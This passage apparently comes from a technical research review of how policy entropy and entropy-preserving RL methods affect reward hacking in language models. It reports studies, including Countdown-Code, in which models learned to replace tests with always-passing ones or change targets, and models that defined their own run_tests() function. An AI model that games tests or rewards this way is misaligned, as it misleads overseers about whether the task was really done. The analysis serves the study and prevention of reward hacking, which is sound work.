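Developers usually log the average entropy per token, but the choice of strategy may happen at a single token. In a 1,000-token answer, a 50/50 choice between solving and overwriting adds only 0.0007 nats to that average, which ordinary variation between batches would hide.

The entropy of the whole answer does contain the choice. Yu and colleagues split this entropy by whether an answer is correct, and the same split works for any label that the text of the answer determines. For an exploit,

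$$H(\text{answer}) = h(s) + s\,H(\text{answer}\mid\text{exploit}) + (1-s)\,H(\text{answer}\mid\text{other})$$

Average token entropy is a weighted average of the two groups' entropies, with no separate term for *h*(*s*). Suppose exploits average 0.2 nats per token because they consist of standard code, while other answers average 0.4. As the exploit's share grows from zero to one half, the average falls from 0.4 to about 0.3, while uncertainty over strategies rises to its maximum. Yu and colleagues found a comparable difference between correct and incorrect answers to the same problems. Incorrect answers had higher token entropy in all 12 models, and the difference was statistically clear in ten.

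Other studies show that average entropy can hide large differences between tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that reinforcement learning mainly changes entropy at the minority of positions where the model was already uncertain. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) traced the largest early drops in entropy to tokens unrelated to the task. In the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), average entropy fell between steps 140 and 220 even as very uncertain tokens became more common.

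Token entropy can also rise while a model's answers become less varied. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers per mathematics problem and measured the entropy of the final answers. For ProRL, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised token entropy from 0.44 to 0.52 nats but cut final-answer entropy from 1.30 to 0.66. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. A developer who wants to know whether a model still varies its strategy therefore has to label and count the strategies.

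### Models that learned the hack only after seeing examples

*Countdown-Code* provides such a count. The model must combine a few given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test. It can earn the reward by solving the problem, replacing the test with one that always passes, or changing the target to a number it can reach.

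Of eight models, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then gave the models supervised training on about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which fewer than 200 (1.2 percent) happened to contain a hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but their hacking rates later peaked at 80 to 90 percent. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

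Some of this resistance came from a shortage of examples. In a separate test with 2,000 examples, 5 to 20 percent of them hacks, Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80 percent. A higher proportion of hacks made the model start hacking sooner but hardly changed its final rate. In two other small models, the lowest proportion also led to a lower final rate.

*Countdown-Code* reports how often two of its trained models hacked at different sampling temperatures. The seeded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3 percent of answers under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and in 85.0 percent at *T* = 1. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned without examples, hacked in 60.7 percent under greedy decoding and 60.0 percent at *T* = 1. The paper interprets the gap in the seeded model as a sign that its policy had collapsed onto one hack.

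The gap may instead mean that the collapse was incomplete, since a policy that always hacked would do so at both temperatures. If the seeded model preferred to hack on nearly every problem but did something else 15 percent of the time, greedy decoding would remove most of the exceptions, much as it did in these results. The smaller model's steady 60 percent could come from a policy that almost always hacks on some problems and almost never on others, which would leave it less uncertain about each one. Random errors at *T* = 1 may also have caused some of the seeded model's hacks to fail. Sampling repeatedly from the same problem would distinguish these explanations.

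The evidence that each model concentrated on one *kind* of hack is stronger. At *T* = 1, more than 99.9 percent of the seeded model's hacks removed the check from the test file, and 0.04 percent changed the target. Every hack by the smaller model changed the target.

### Whether the honest strategy or the exploit wins first

If an honest strategy becomes dominant first, entropy collapse makes the model sample fewer exploits. Rare correct solutions disappear in a similar way. Wu and colleagues gave models a thousand or more attempts at most problems and recorded which they solved at least once. After reinforcement learning, a later version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its starting model had not, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Rare exploits should also disappear from samples if they are no more useful to training than those lost solutions.

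This protection is weaker on unfamiliar tasks. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell less on prompts unlike the training problems, so a model that has settled on honest solutions in mathematics may still vary its behaviour in a new coding environment.

If an exploit becomes dominant first, entropy collapse makes honest solutions rarer. When hacking rose sharply in *Countdown-Code*, honest accuracy levelled off in the two models that needed no examples and fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Closing the loophole later may not bring the honest strategy back, because once exploits earn nothing, the model learns only from groups that contain an honest success. With 16 rollouts per group, 93 percent of groups contain one when honest solutions have a probability of 15 percent, but only 1.6 percent do when the probability is 0.1 percent.

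A policy can get stuck when nearly every rollout fails. In a run by Yu and colleagues, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent within 400 steps, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. The model never recovered, because in most groups every rollout then received the same reward. Although an exploit did not cause this collapse, a policy with only one strategy would face the same problem once that strategy stopped earning reward.

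### How long an honest lead protects against exploits

Entropy collapse makes an exploit rare but not impossible. Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability 0.3, uses an exploit with probability 0.001 and otherwise fails. The exploit earns the same reward as a solution, and each strategy has its own logit. Under policy gradient, each time failures become a hundred times rarer relative to solutions, the exploit becomes ten times rarer relative to solutions.

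| Failures | Exploit's probability | Average wait at 256 rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 4 steps |
| 1% | 0.02% | 18 steps |
| 0.01% | 0.002% | 180 steps |

Even after the policy has almost mastered the problem, the exploit still appears within an ordinary training run. The exploit also declines more slowly, because groups without failures produce no update.

An exploit that earns the same reward as a solution has zero advantage when every other rollout in its group solves the problem, but an advantage of 3.87 when it is the only success among 16 rollouts. Training therefore doesn't reinforce the exploit on problems the model has mastered, but the exploit can still take hold on other problems and spread from there.

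An exploit that earns even slightly more than an honest solution can spread even on problems the model has mastered. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so if 15 solutions earn 1.00 and one exploit earns 1.01, the exploit's advantage is 3.87. Prime Intellect's runs are consistent with this, since the hidden keyword spread readily when the visible task already earned full marks. However, those models had mastered the visible task from the start and had not lost variety over a long run. Nobody appears to have tested whether a policy that has collapsed onto honest solutions resists an exploit for longer than a fresh one.

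If a more elaborate exploit starts with a probability of one in a billion, the same fivefold or fiftyfold decline hardly matters, because the model was already unlikely to sample it. Entropy collapse protects most against exploits of intermediate rarity, which the starting policy would have sampled a few times but the collapsed policy probably won't sample at all.

### Selection on the rate of variation

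Mutation rates evolve too, because genes affect how accurately an organism copies its DNA. In Eigen's example, a master sequence of 100 units copies itself twice as fast as its rivals. For every copy a rival makes, the master makes 1.48 accurate copies at an error rate of 0.003 per unit, and 1.81 at an error rate of 0.001. If accuracy is inherited, the more accurate version gains about 22 percent on the other in every generation. More generally, a gene that lowers the mutation rate tends to spread in a large population at equilibrium under constant selection, a result population geneticists call the reduction principle.

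Mintz and Fu (2022), in *The Point of No Return*, used simple models with constant fitness to look for cases where selection does not favour lower mutation rates. They calculated how fast a population grows at each mutation rate, since a new rate can invade if it gives faster growth. Selection usually favoured lower rates. But in a model with sequences of two units, where each unit could be one of two kinds, selection favoured still higher rates once the error rate passed about 75 percent per unit. At such rates a sequence turns into its opposite and then back, so many grandchildren resemble their grandparent. Mintz and Fu consider this case unlikely in real organisms. In some of their other models, a population could also settle at a mutation rate above zero.

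Training selects for policies that vary less. A solution with 2,000 critical tokens succeeds 82 percent of the time when the error rate is 0.0001 per token, and 98 percent when it is 0.00001. Because more certain policies earn more reward, the updates make the policy more certain. They can also enlarge the logits to cancel a higher temperature. The updates don't account for what variation might discover later, because the advantage depends only on the rewards from current rollouts.

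High mutation rates can nevertheless spread in populations that are still adapting. Sniegowski, Gerrish and Lenski reported in 1997 that three of the 12 *E. coli* populations in Richard Lenski's long-running experiment had evolved much higher mutation rates within 10,000 generations. A bacterium with faulty DNA repair, known as a mutator, produces more mutations of every kind. When one of these mutations is beneficial, the bacterium's descendants inherit both it and the faulty repair, so the high mutation rate spreads too.

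An ordinary policy has no equivalent of a mutator lineage, since the sampler draws every rollout from the same weights. When an improbable token leads to a successful exploit, the update reinforces that token, not the uncertainty that produced it, so entropy rises only until the token becomes common. A learned temperature, as in the method of Zhou and colleagues, is closer to a mutator, because a successful exploit also reinforces the high temperature that helped the model find it. Once the exploit was common, the model would produce it more reliably at a lower temperature, so the same reward would favour lowering the temperature. Similarly, another of Lenski's populations became a mutator later in the experiment and then evolved part of the way back to a lower mutation rate.

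## Methods that keep entropy up, and what they do to exploits

Training favours policies that vary less, so developers have built several methods to stop policy entropy from collapsing. They judge these methods almost entirely by accuracy in mathematics. A method's effect on an exploit depends on whether it makes all rare tokens more common, helps only those that have earned reward, or limits behaviour that is already common.

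*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods by how they treat common and rare tokens in rewarded and failed answers. As under the covariance rule, entropy rises when training rewards rare tokens or penalises common ones, and falls when it rewards common tokens or penalises rare ones.

A sampled token can be rare or common, and rewarded or penalised, and a method can raise entropy by acting on any of these four cases. An exploit's opening token is rare and rewarded when the exploit first succeeds, but rare and penalised when a clumsy attempt fails. Two methods that produce the same entropy curve can therefore have quite different effects on an exploit.

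### The plain entropy bonus

Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients for the entropy bonus. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus hardly affected entropy, and at 0.01 entropy rose out of control. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than with the other methods they compared. They also tried a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept entropy stable but made accuracy worse.

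An entropy bonus coefficient that works in one run can fail in another. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, describes two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same coefficient. Entropy fell when the training data contained only mathematics and rose sharply when they also contained programming. A coefficient can also stop working partway through a run. Shen trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a constant coefficient of 0.002. Entropy was stable at first, but after about 200 steps it fluctuated wildly and accuracy stopped improving.

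Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, examined a model after such an explosion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus coefficient of 0.005, and entropy exploded by step 40. Before training, a few sensible tokens had nearly all the probability at the start of an answer. Afterwards, the distribution there was close to uniform over the whole vocabulary, and entropy was high at nearly every position in the answer. They attribute this to the size of the vocabulary and the length of the answers. Spreading probability over thousands of useless tokens is the easiest way to gain entropy, and each strange token makes the next one harder to predict.

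A coefficient of 0.005 was safe for Cui and colleagues, and their result may differ from that of Jiang and colleagues because the two groups scaled advantages differently. Jiang and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide advantages by their standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, that standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. Without the division, a coefficient of 0.005 has at least as much relative weight as 0.01 has under GRPO, and Cui and colleagues saw entropy explode at 0.01.

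These coefficients are about a tenth of the 0.087 threshold calculated earlier for the policy that training would eventually reach. Feedback probably explains much of the gap. As answers become noisier, more groups contain only failures, and in those groups the reward has no effect while the bonus still raises entropy.

The bonus is also part of what the model learns to maximise, so it can create a new exploit. *Re:Form* (2025) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language that lets a computer verify programs. The share of answers that continued after the program was complete rose from about 1 percent before reinforcement learning to about 80 percent with an entropy bonus. The extra tokens came too late to serve as reasoning, but they could add entropy without spoiling the program. The bonus also improved the chance of getting at least one good answer in 128 attempts, so some of the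 added variety was useful.

On hard problems, an entropy bonus may make outputs more random without helping the model find new solutions. *POPE* (2026) combined the bonus with a penalty for moving away from the starting model and found that entropy exploded early in training, while few additional problems became solvable.

### Bonuses for plausible tokens only

Shen's method, AEnt, computes the entropy bonus over only the more probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, and adjusts the bonus's coefficient during training. In one experiment, AEnt raised the coefficient when this restricted entropy fell below 0.15 nats and lowered it when the entropy exceeded 0.24 nats. The coefficient started at 0.002 and could range from 0.0006 to 0.009.

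Averaging Shen's results over six mathematics benchmarks gives the following accuracies in percent.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0 | 61.6 |
| GRPO with a plain bonus | 45.2 | 62.5 |
| AEnt | 46.8 | 64.4 |

Shen designed the restriction to reduce the bias that a bonus introduces in a large vocabulary. But the first of these runs removed only the bottom third of the tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000, that lowers the ln *V* in the bias bound from 11.9 to 11.5, which seems too little to explain the gain. When Shen kept AEnt's coefficient constant instead of adjusting it, accuracy was similar, but entropy grew uncontrollably and the answers became longer and more repetitive.

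Jiang and colleagues restrict the bonus much more tightly in their method, SIREN. At each position it considers only the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level, as nucleus sampling does. It then applies the bonus only at the most uncertain positions in each answer. SIREN also pulls entropy towards its starting value instead of pushing it upwards without limit, by subtracting a penalty proportional to

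$$(\bar H - H_0)^2$$

where *H̄* is the average entropy over the selected tokens and positions, and *H*₀ is its value at the first step.

The choice between the two restrictions determines whether a rare exploit's token can receive the bonus. In the earlier example, with one token at 0.95 and fifty at 0.001, cutting the vocabulary by a third would leave the exploit's token eligible. Keeping only the tokens that make up 95 percent of the probability would exclude it, and SIREN would probably not apply the bonus at that position anyway because entropy there is low. SIREN is therefore likely to preserve variety among tokens that already have substantial probability and do little for an exploit that the model almost never starts.

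### Limits on how fast a token can change

GRPO's usual clipping limits, 1.2 times a token's old probability in rewarded answers and 0.8 times in failed ones, mainly restrain rare tokens.

*DAPO* (2025) raised the upper clipping limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower limit unchanged, a change called clip-higher. If a token with probability 0.01 opens a successful answer, its gradient becomes zero once its probability exceeds 0.012 under the old limit, or 0.0128 under the new one. In the DAPO runs, tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

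The limit applies to the token's new probability in each batch, so the small difference compounds. A token that reaches the limit every time needs about 22 batches to grow from 0.01 to 0.5 at a limit of 1.2, and about 16 at 1.28. Starting from 0.001, it needs about 35 and 26 batches, respectively. A token can need fewer batches than this, because one update can overshoot the limit and shared weights can raise the token's probability further.

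Clipping matters only when the developer makes several updates from the same batch, because on the first update the current and old probabilities are equal and no token has reached a limit. The DAPO setup used 16 updates per batch.

Adding clip-higher raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 36 to 38 percent. Dynamic sampling raised it more, from 42 to 50 percent. This method discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and samples until the batch is full. It could also make exploits more likely to be found and reinforced, because when most groups contain only failures, the policy has to write many more rollouts for each update, and a group with a single successful exploit always stays in the batch.

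Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effects of the two clipping limits. The upper limit lowers entropy by restricting increases in the probability of rare tokens that are rewarded, and the lower limit raises entropy by restricting further decreases in the probability of rare tokens that are penalized. Their proof assumes that one token has most of the probability at each position. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top token had at least 70 percent of the probability at 88 percent of positions before training and at 97 percent after 360 steps. A model with random initial weights lacks this concentration of probability, and clipping had no consistent effect on its entropy.

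Park and colleagues tested the clipping limits in a real network by copying the model and optimiser state after one update and changing only the clipping in the next. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with each of three settings and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks.

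| Limits | Solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Removing the upper limit made the model solve more problems at least once but hardly changed its average accuracy. This would be expected if the change mainly affects rare successes, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the standard deviations between runs were 2.6 to 4.7 points.

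Clip-higher can also raise entropy too much. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an upper clipping limit of 1.28. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high, but accuracy later stopped improving. The words at uncertain positions also became less varied. Early in training they often included "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 200 they were mostly formulaic words such as "so" and "let". On the hard problems in *POPE*, a higher upper limit raised entropy but made no more problems solvable than the entropy bonus did.

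### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues designed two methods that leave most tokens alone and restrain the few that lower entropy most. They give each token in a batch the score

$$\big(\ln \pi(y) - \overline{\ln \pi}\big)\big(A(y) - \bar A\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. The average score is the covariance that drives entropy down. It was only 0.003 at the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, while the top 0.02 percent of tokens averaged 5.65.

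Clip-Cov randomly picks 0.02 percent of tokens from those scoring between 1 and 5 and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring 0.2 percent, or 0.02 percent for a larger model, and penalises any change in their probabilities. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did.

A token can get a high score by being common in a rewarded answer or by being rare in a failed one. Nearly all the highest scores probably come from rare tokens in failed answers. With eight rollouts per prompt, an advantage cannot exceed 2.65, so if the average surprise is 0.3 nats, even a token with probability 1 in a rewarded answer scores at most 0.8. A token with probability 0.01 in a failed answer scores 4.3 if half of its group failed. The main effect of these methods may therefore be to reduce the penalties on rare tokens, much as the lower clipping limit does, rather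 than to restrain common behaviour.

Accuracy gains from the two methods have varied between studies. The next table gives average accuracy in percent. Cui and colleagues used seven benchmarks and Jiang and colleagues used five, so the accuracies can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Cui and colleagues, 7B | Cui and colleagues, 32B | Jiang and colleagues, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO or Dr. GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
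| Plain bonus | – | – | 44.5 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | – |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 43.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 44.5 |
| SIREN | – | – | 46.1 |

In each study, the researchers' own method did best. Hao and colleagues also question the score, because they found almost no correlation between a covariance estimate and the actual change in entropy at individual positions, compared with about 0.4 for their own formula. Their method, STEER, uses that formula to give less weight to tokens whose updates would change entropy too much.

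### Quantile advantages

Most of these methods aim only to prevent entropy collapse. Wu and colleagues also wanted to prevent entropy explosion, so they replaced the baseline in GRPO's advantage calculation, the group's mean reward, with a quantile of the group's rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and their default setting of 0.4, the baseline is 0 if at most 60 percent of the group succeeded and 1 otherwise. The update therefore reinforces only the successes on hard prompts and penalises only the failures on easy ones.

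The following table applies this rule to two groups of 16 in which an exploit earns the same reward as a solution.

| Group | Exploit, GRPO | Exploit, quantile | Failure, GRPO | Failure, quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 exploit, 15 failures | +3.87 | +4.13 | −0.26 | 0 |
| 12 solutions, 1 exploit, 3 failures | +0.48 | 0 | −2.08 | −2.56 |

When Wu and colleagues added the quantile baseline to clip-higher, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 39.7 to 48.2 percent. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts barely changed, from 71.2 to 71.6 percent, so the gain came mostly from more reliably solving problems it could already solve some of the time. About 80 percent of answers had an advantage of zero and did not directly contribute to the update.

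They also derive bounds on how much one update can change entropy, and argue that the quantile baseline prevents both collapse and explosion. Their derivation assumes that changing the baseline changes the average push on each answer. But a constant baseline doesn't change that average when the rollouts come from the current policy, so the benefits they measured probably depend on clipping, repeated updates and sampling noise. It fits this explanation that the most useful part of the method changed with the clipping limit. With a limit of 1.28, ignoring failures on hard prompts gave nearly the full benefit, while with a limit of 1.20, ignoring successes on easy prompts mattered more.

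### Better scores with lower entropy

Scores can improve while entropy falls. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained models on mathematics with spurious rewards of 0 or 1, assigned to each answer by a fair coin flip. The entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems improved in some runs of both kinds.

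Earlier researchers had attributed such gains to the upper clipping limit, which favours answers the model already tends to give. Chen and colleagues disagree because accuracy often improved when they removed clipping, and clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens in this model. Without clipping, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but then its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. Falling entropy did not guarantee improvement. When they trained the Qwen model on harder problems, its accuracy fluctuated without a clear gain.

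Park and colleagues emphasize entropy more. Entropy fell in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo models they trained with random rewards, and they suggest that this drop may be the main effect of such training. Both groups agree that clipping can make a policy more certain even when the reward contains no information.

That finding has an implication for exploits that neither group tested. A random reward cannot select for an exploit, but training that concentrates probability on the most common behaviour would make an exploit more frequent if the model already used it most of the time. Rising accuracy and falling entropy are therefore weak evidence that the reward measures the right thing.

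### What these methods should do to exploits

Only the plain entropy bonus appears to have a published test against reward hacking. In Çağatan and Zhao's text games, no entropy coefficient removed the hacking. Nobody appears to have measured exploit rates under AEnt, SIREN, clip-higher, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov or quantile advantages. The next table is therefore inferred from the update rules and assumes an exploit that starts out rare and earns full reward when it works.

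| Method | Before the exploit first succeeds | After it first succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | Slightly more attempts, along with more of every other rare token | More noise, which spoils long exploits most |
| AEnt | Slightly more attempts if the opening token is in the kept set | Less noise than with a plain bonus |
| SIREN | Little effect if the model is confident where the exploit begins | Preserves the choice once it has become plausible |
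| Clip-higher | No direct effect | Faster growth when updates are large |
| Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, stronger lower clipping | Failed attempts make the exploit less rare than they otherwise would | Little direct effect |
| Quantile advantages | No direct penalty for failed attempts on hard prompts | Reinforcement on hard prompts, none on easy ones |

These methods cannot separate a new proof from a new loophole unless the reward scores them differently. They respond to a token's probability, its advantage and sometimes the entropy at its position. If a correct solution and an exploit begin with equally improbable tokens, at similar positions and on similar prompts, and earn the same reward, the update treats them alike. A method that helps a model learn rare correct solutions should therefore also help it learn equally rare exploits.

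As a rough estimate, the mathematics results suggest that this help is moderate for exploits the model already samples occasionally and small for exploits it almost never samples. Removing the upper clipping limit increased the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by five percentage points, while more entropy on the hardest problems in *POPE* produced few new solutions. But an exploit on a hard problem may be far easier to find than a solution, so the *POPE* result does not rule out a larger effect.

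The clipping limit may not be what slows an exploit's growth. In Prime Intellect's keyword runs, the share of stories containing the rewarded word grew by an average of 6 to 21 percent per step, depending on the word. If the word's probability at each position grew at a similar rate, an upper limit of 1.2 would have restrained mainly the fastest growth. Clip-higher should matter more in runs with higher learning rates or many updates per batch.

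The same methods could help honest solutions recover after an exploit has taken over and a developer closes the loophole. Honest solutions would then be the rare successes. With an upper limit of 1.2, their probability would need at least about 35 batches to grow from 0.001 to 0.5, and raising the limit to 1.28 would cut that to about 26. Keeping entropy up beforehand would also make the model more likely to still sample honest solutions. While the loophole remains open, though, an honest solution has no advantage over an exploit that earns the same reward.

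Other methods act on hacking more directly. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalise large gradients, which steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. They found that a learned reward tends to be more accurate for such policies, and that the penalty stopped models from hacking a language model that judged their mathematics. The penalty addresses errors in the reward rather than how much variation the policy produces.

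*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a regulariser called PPR that does nearly the opposite of an entropy bonus. It discourages hacking during training, so the update has fewer hacks to reinforce. In the paper's coding tasks, a model could define its own run_tests() function, as in the environment of Deng and colleagues. Without a countermeasure, 49.8 percent of answers defined such a function and gave an incorrect solution when the test prompt matched the training prompt. PPR suppressed hacking under every prompt tested and kept the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning, without changing the reward or detecting individual exploits.
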